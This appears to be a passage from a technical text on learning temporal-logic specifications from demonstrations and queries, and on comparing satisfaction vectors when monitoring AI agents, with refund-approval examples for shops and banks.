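Demonstrations provide only acceptable traces, and they are often the only data available because collecting unacceptable ones, of bad driving for example, would be dangerous. However, the smallest formula that fits any set of acceptable traces is *true*, which accepts everything. Neider and Roy describe one remedy, which is to set a maximum size and look for a formula that is as strict as possible while still accepting the demonstrations. The resulting formula can be too strict. If every demonstration happens to begin with a greeting, the formula may require one.

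For systems that involve chance, labelled traces may not be enough, because a good strategy can fail on a particular run and a bad one can succeed. Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, therefore learn from probabilistic models of whole strategies, labelled good or bad. One resulting formula requires a robot to have at least a 90% probability of fetching coffee and then reaching the office, and at least a 90% probability of avoiding the decorations. They note that the solution need not be unique. If the good strategies succeed at least 95% of the time and the bad ones at most 60%, any threshold between those figures separates them.

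It is more efficient to choose by asking a person about traces on which the candidates disagree, as in the earlier check for wrong formulas. In the shop's example, if the manager says that "message only" and "check, message, refund" are both acceptable, only one of the four formulas remains. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* tested this approach on 36 target formulas. The program kept a list of all consistent formulas up to a set size, sometimes starting with millions. When it compared all the remaining candidates, it found a formula equivalent to the target in every run. For targets without a particular environment, it needed an average of 16.2 labelled traces, including ten initial ones.

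These results depend on a perfect teacher, a program that simulated the person, knew the target formula and made no mistakes. The learner was also told the target's size to within one. Each label permanently removes all formulas that disagree with it, so a single wrong answer would remove the right formula. If a person mislabels 5% of traces, the chance that 16 answers are all correct is 44%. Neither of the two earlier studies of people reading specifications suggests that every label would be right.

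The paper also tested hints, such as "every pickup must be followed by a delivery". Correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16%. When the learner used incorrect hints to exclude formulas, it found the target in only 54% to 74% of runs. Using hints only to decide which formulas to compare first was much safer, because a wrong hint then didn't exclude any formulas.

An ambiguity in a specification can be harmless in one environment but matter in another. A simulated taxi can deliver a passenger only after picking one up, so "eventually deliver" and "pick up, then eventually deliver" accept the same possible traces. If a fault later allows the system to record a delivery without a pickup, only the first formula accepts the trace. A shop that learns its rules from its own agent's conversations faces the same risk when it replaces the agent.

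Learning can save a team from writing formulas, but someone still has to choose the propositions and decide which traces are acceptable. Two shops with different approval limits accept different traces, so learning gives them different formulas. Local specifications should differ in this way, but it means that learning does not produce a universal one.

### Reading and comparing satisfaction vectors

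Under a partial specification, a satisfaction vector covers only the listed requirements. If every formula states a necessary condition for acceptable behaviour and the labels are correct, a single 0 shows that the trace is unacceptable. A vector of all 1s shows only that the monitor found no violation of these formulas, so the agent may still have leaked a password or given bad advice.

Two systems' vectors are comparable only if the same entry means the same thing in both. Suppose shop A requires approval for refunds above $500 and reports that 98% of its agent's conversations satisfy the rule. Shop B sets the limit at $200 and reports 90%. Shop A's agent seems better, but shop B's rule is stricter. If the traces record the amounts and approvals, both shops can check both rules. The results might be:

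| | Approval above $500 | Approval above $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop A's agent | 98% | 85% |
| Shop B's agent | 99% | 90% |

Shop B's agent is better on both rules, provided the two agents handled similar requests. If shop A's customers ask for large refunds more often, its agent has more chances to break either rule. The shops should then give both agents the same test requests, or at least compare only the conversations where a refund was large enough to trigger the rule.

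Identical formulas can also express different requirements. A bank and a shop may both use G(refund → O verified), but the bank may label a customer *verified* only after checking two documents, while the shop accepts a code sent by email. The entries for this formula in their vectors then have the same name but different meanings.

An LLM judge's error rates can differ between agents even when the propositions mean the same thing, so the shops need to validate the labelling function on both agents.

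The way a system records events can also change a verdict. Barke and Murali give the example of a rule that an agent must release a resource, such as a file, before anyone acquires it again. An agent acquires the file and passes it to a helper. One recording method records the release before the helper starts, and another records it after the helper has finished. If the helper's use of the file counts as a new acquisition, the first record satisfies the rule and the second violates it, although the agents did the same thing. Comparing two systems therefore requires the same rules for turning events into trace entries, as well as the same formulas and tolerances.

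If two specifications share only some rules, results on the shared rules may still be comparable. A bank with twelve rules and a shop with four can compare how often their agents reveal card numbers, if they detect card numbers in the same way and test the agents on similar conversations. Their overall scores are not comparable, because those also depend on the other rules, and the bank's agent is tested on eight more rules than the shop's.
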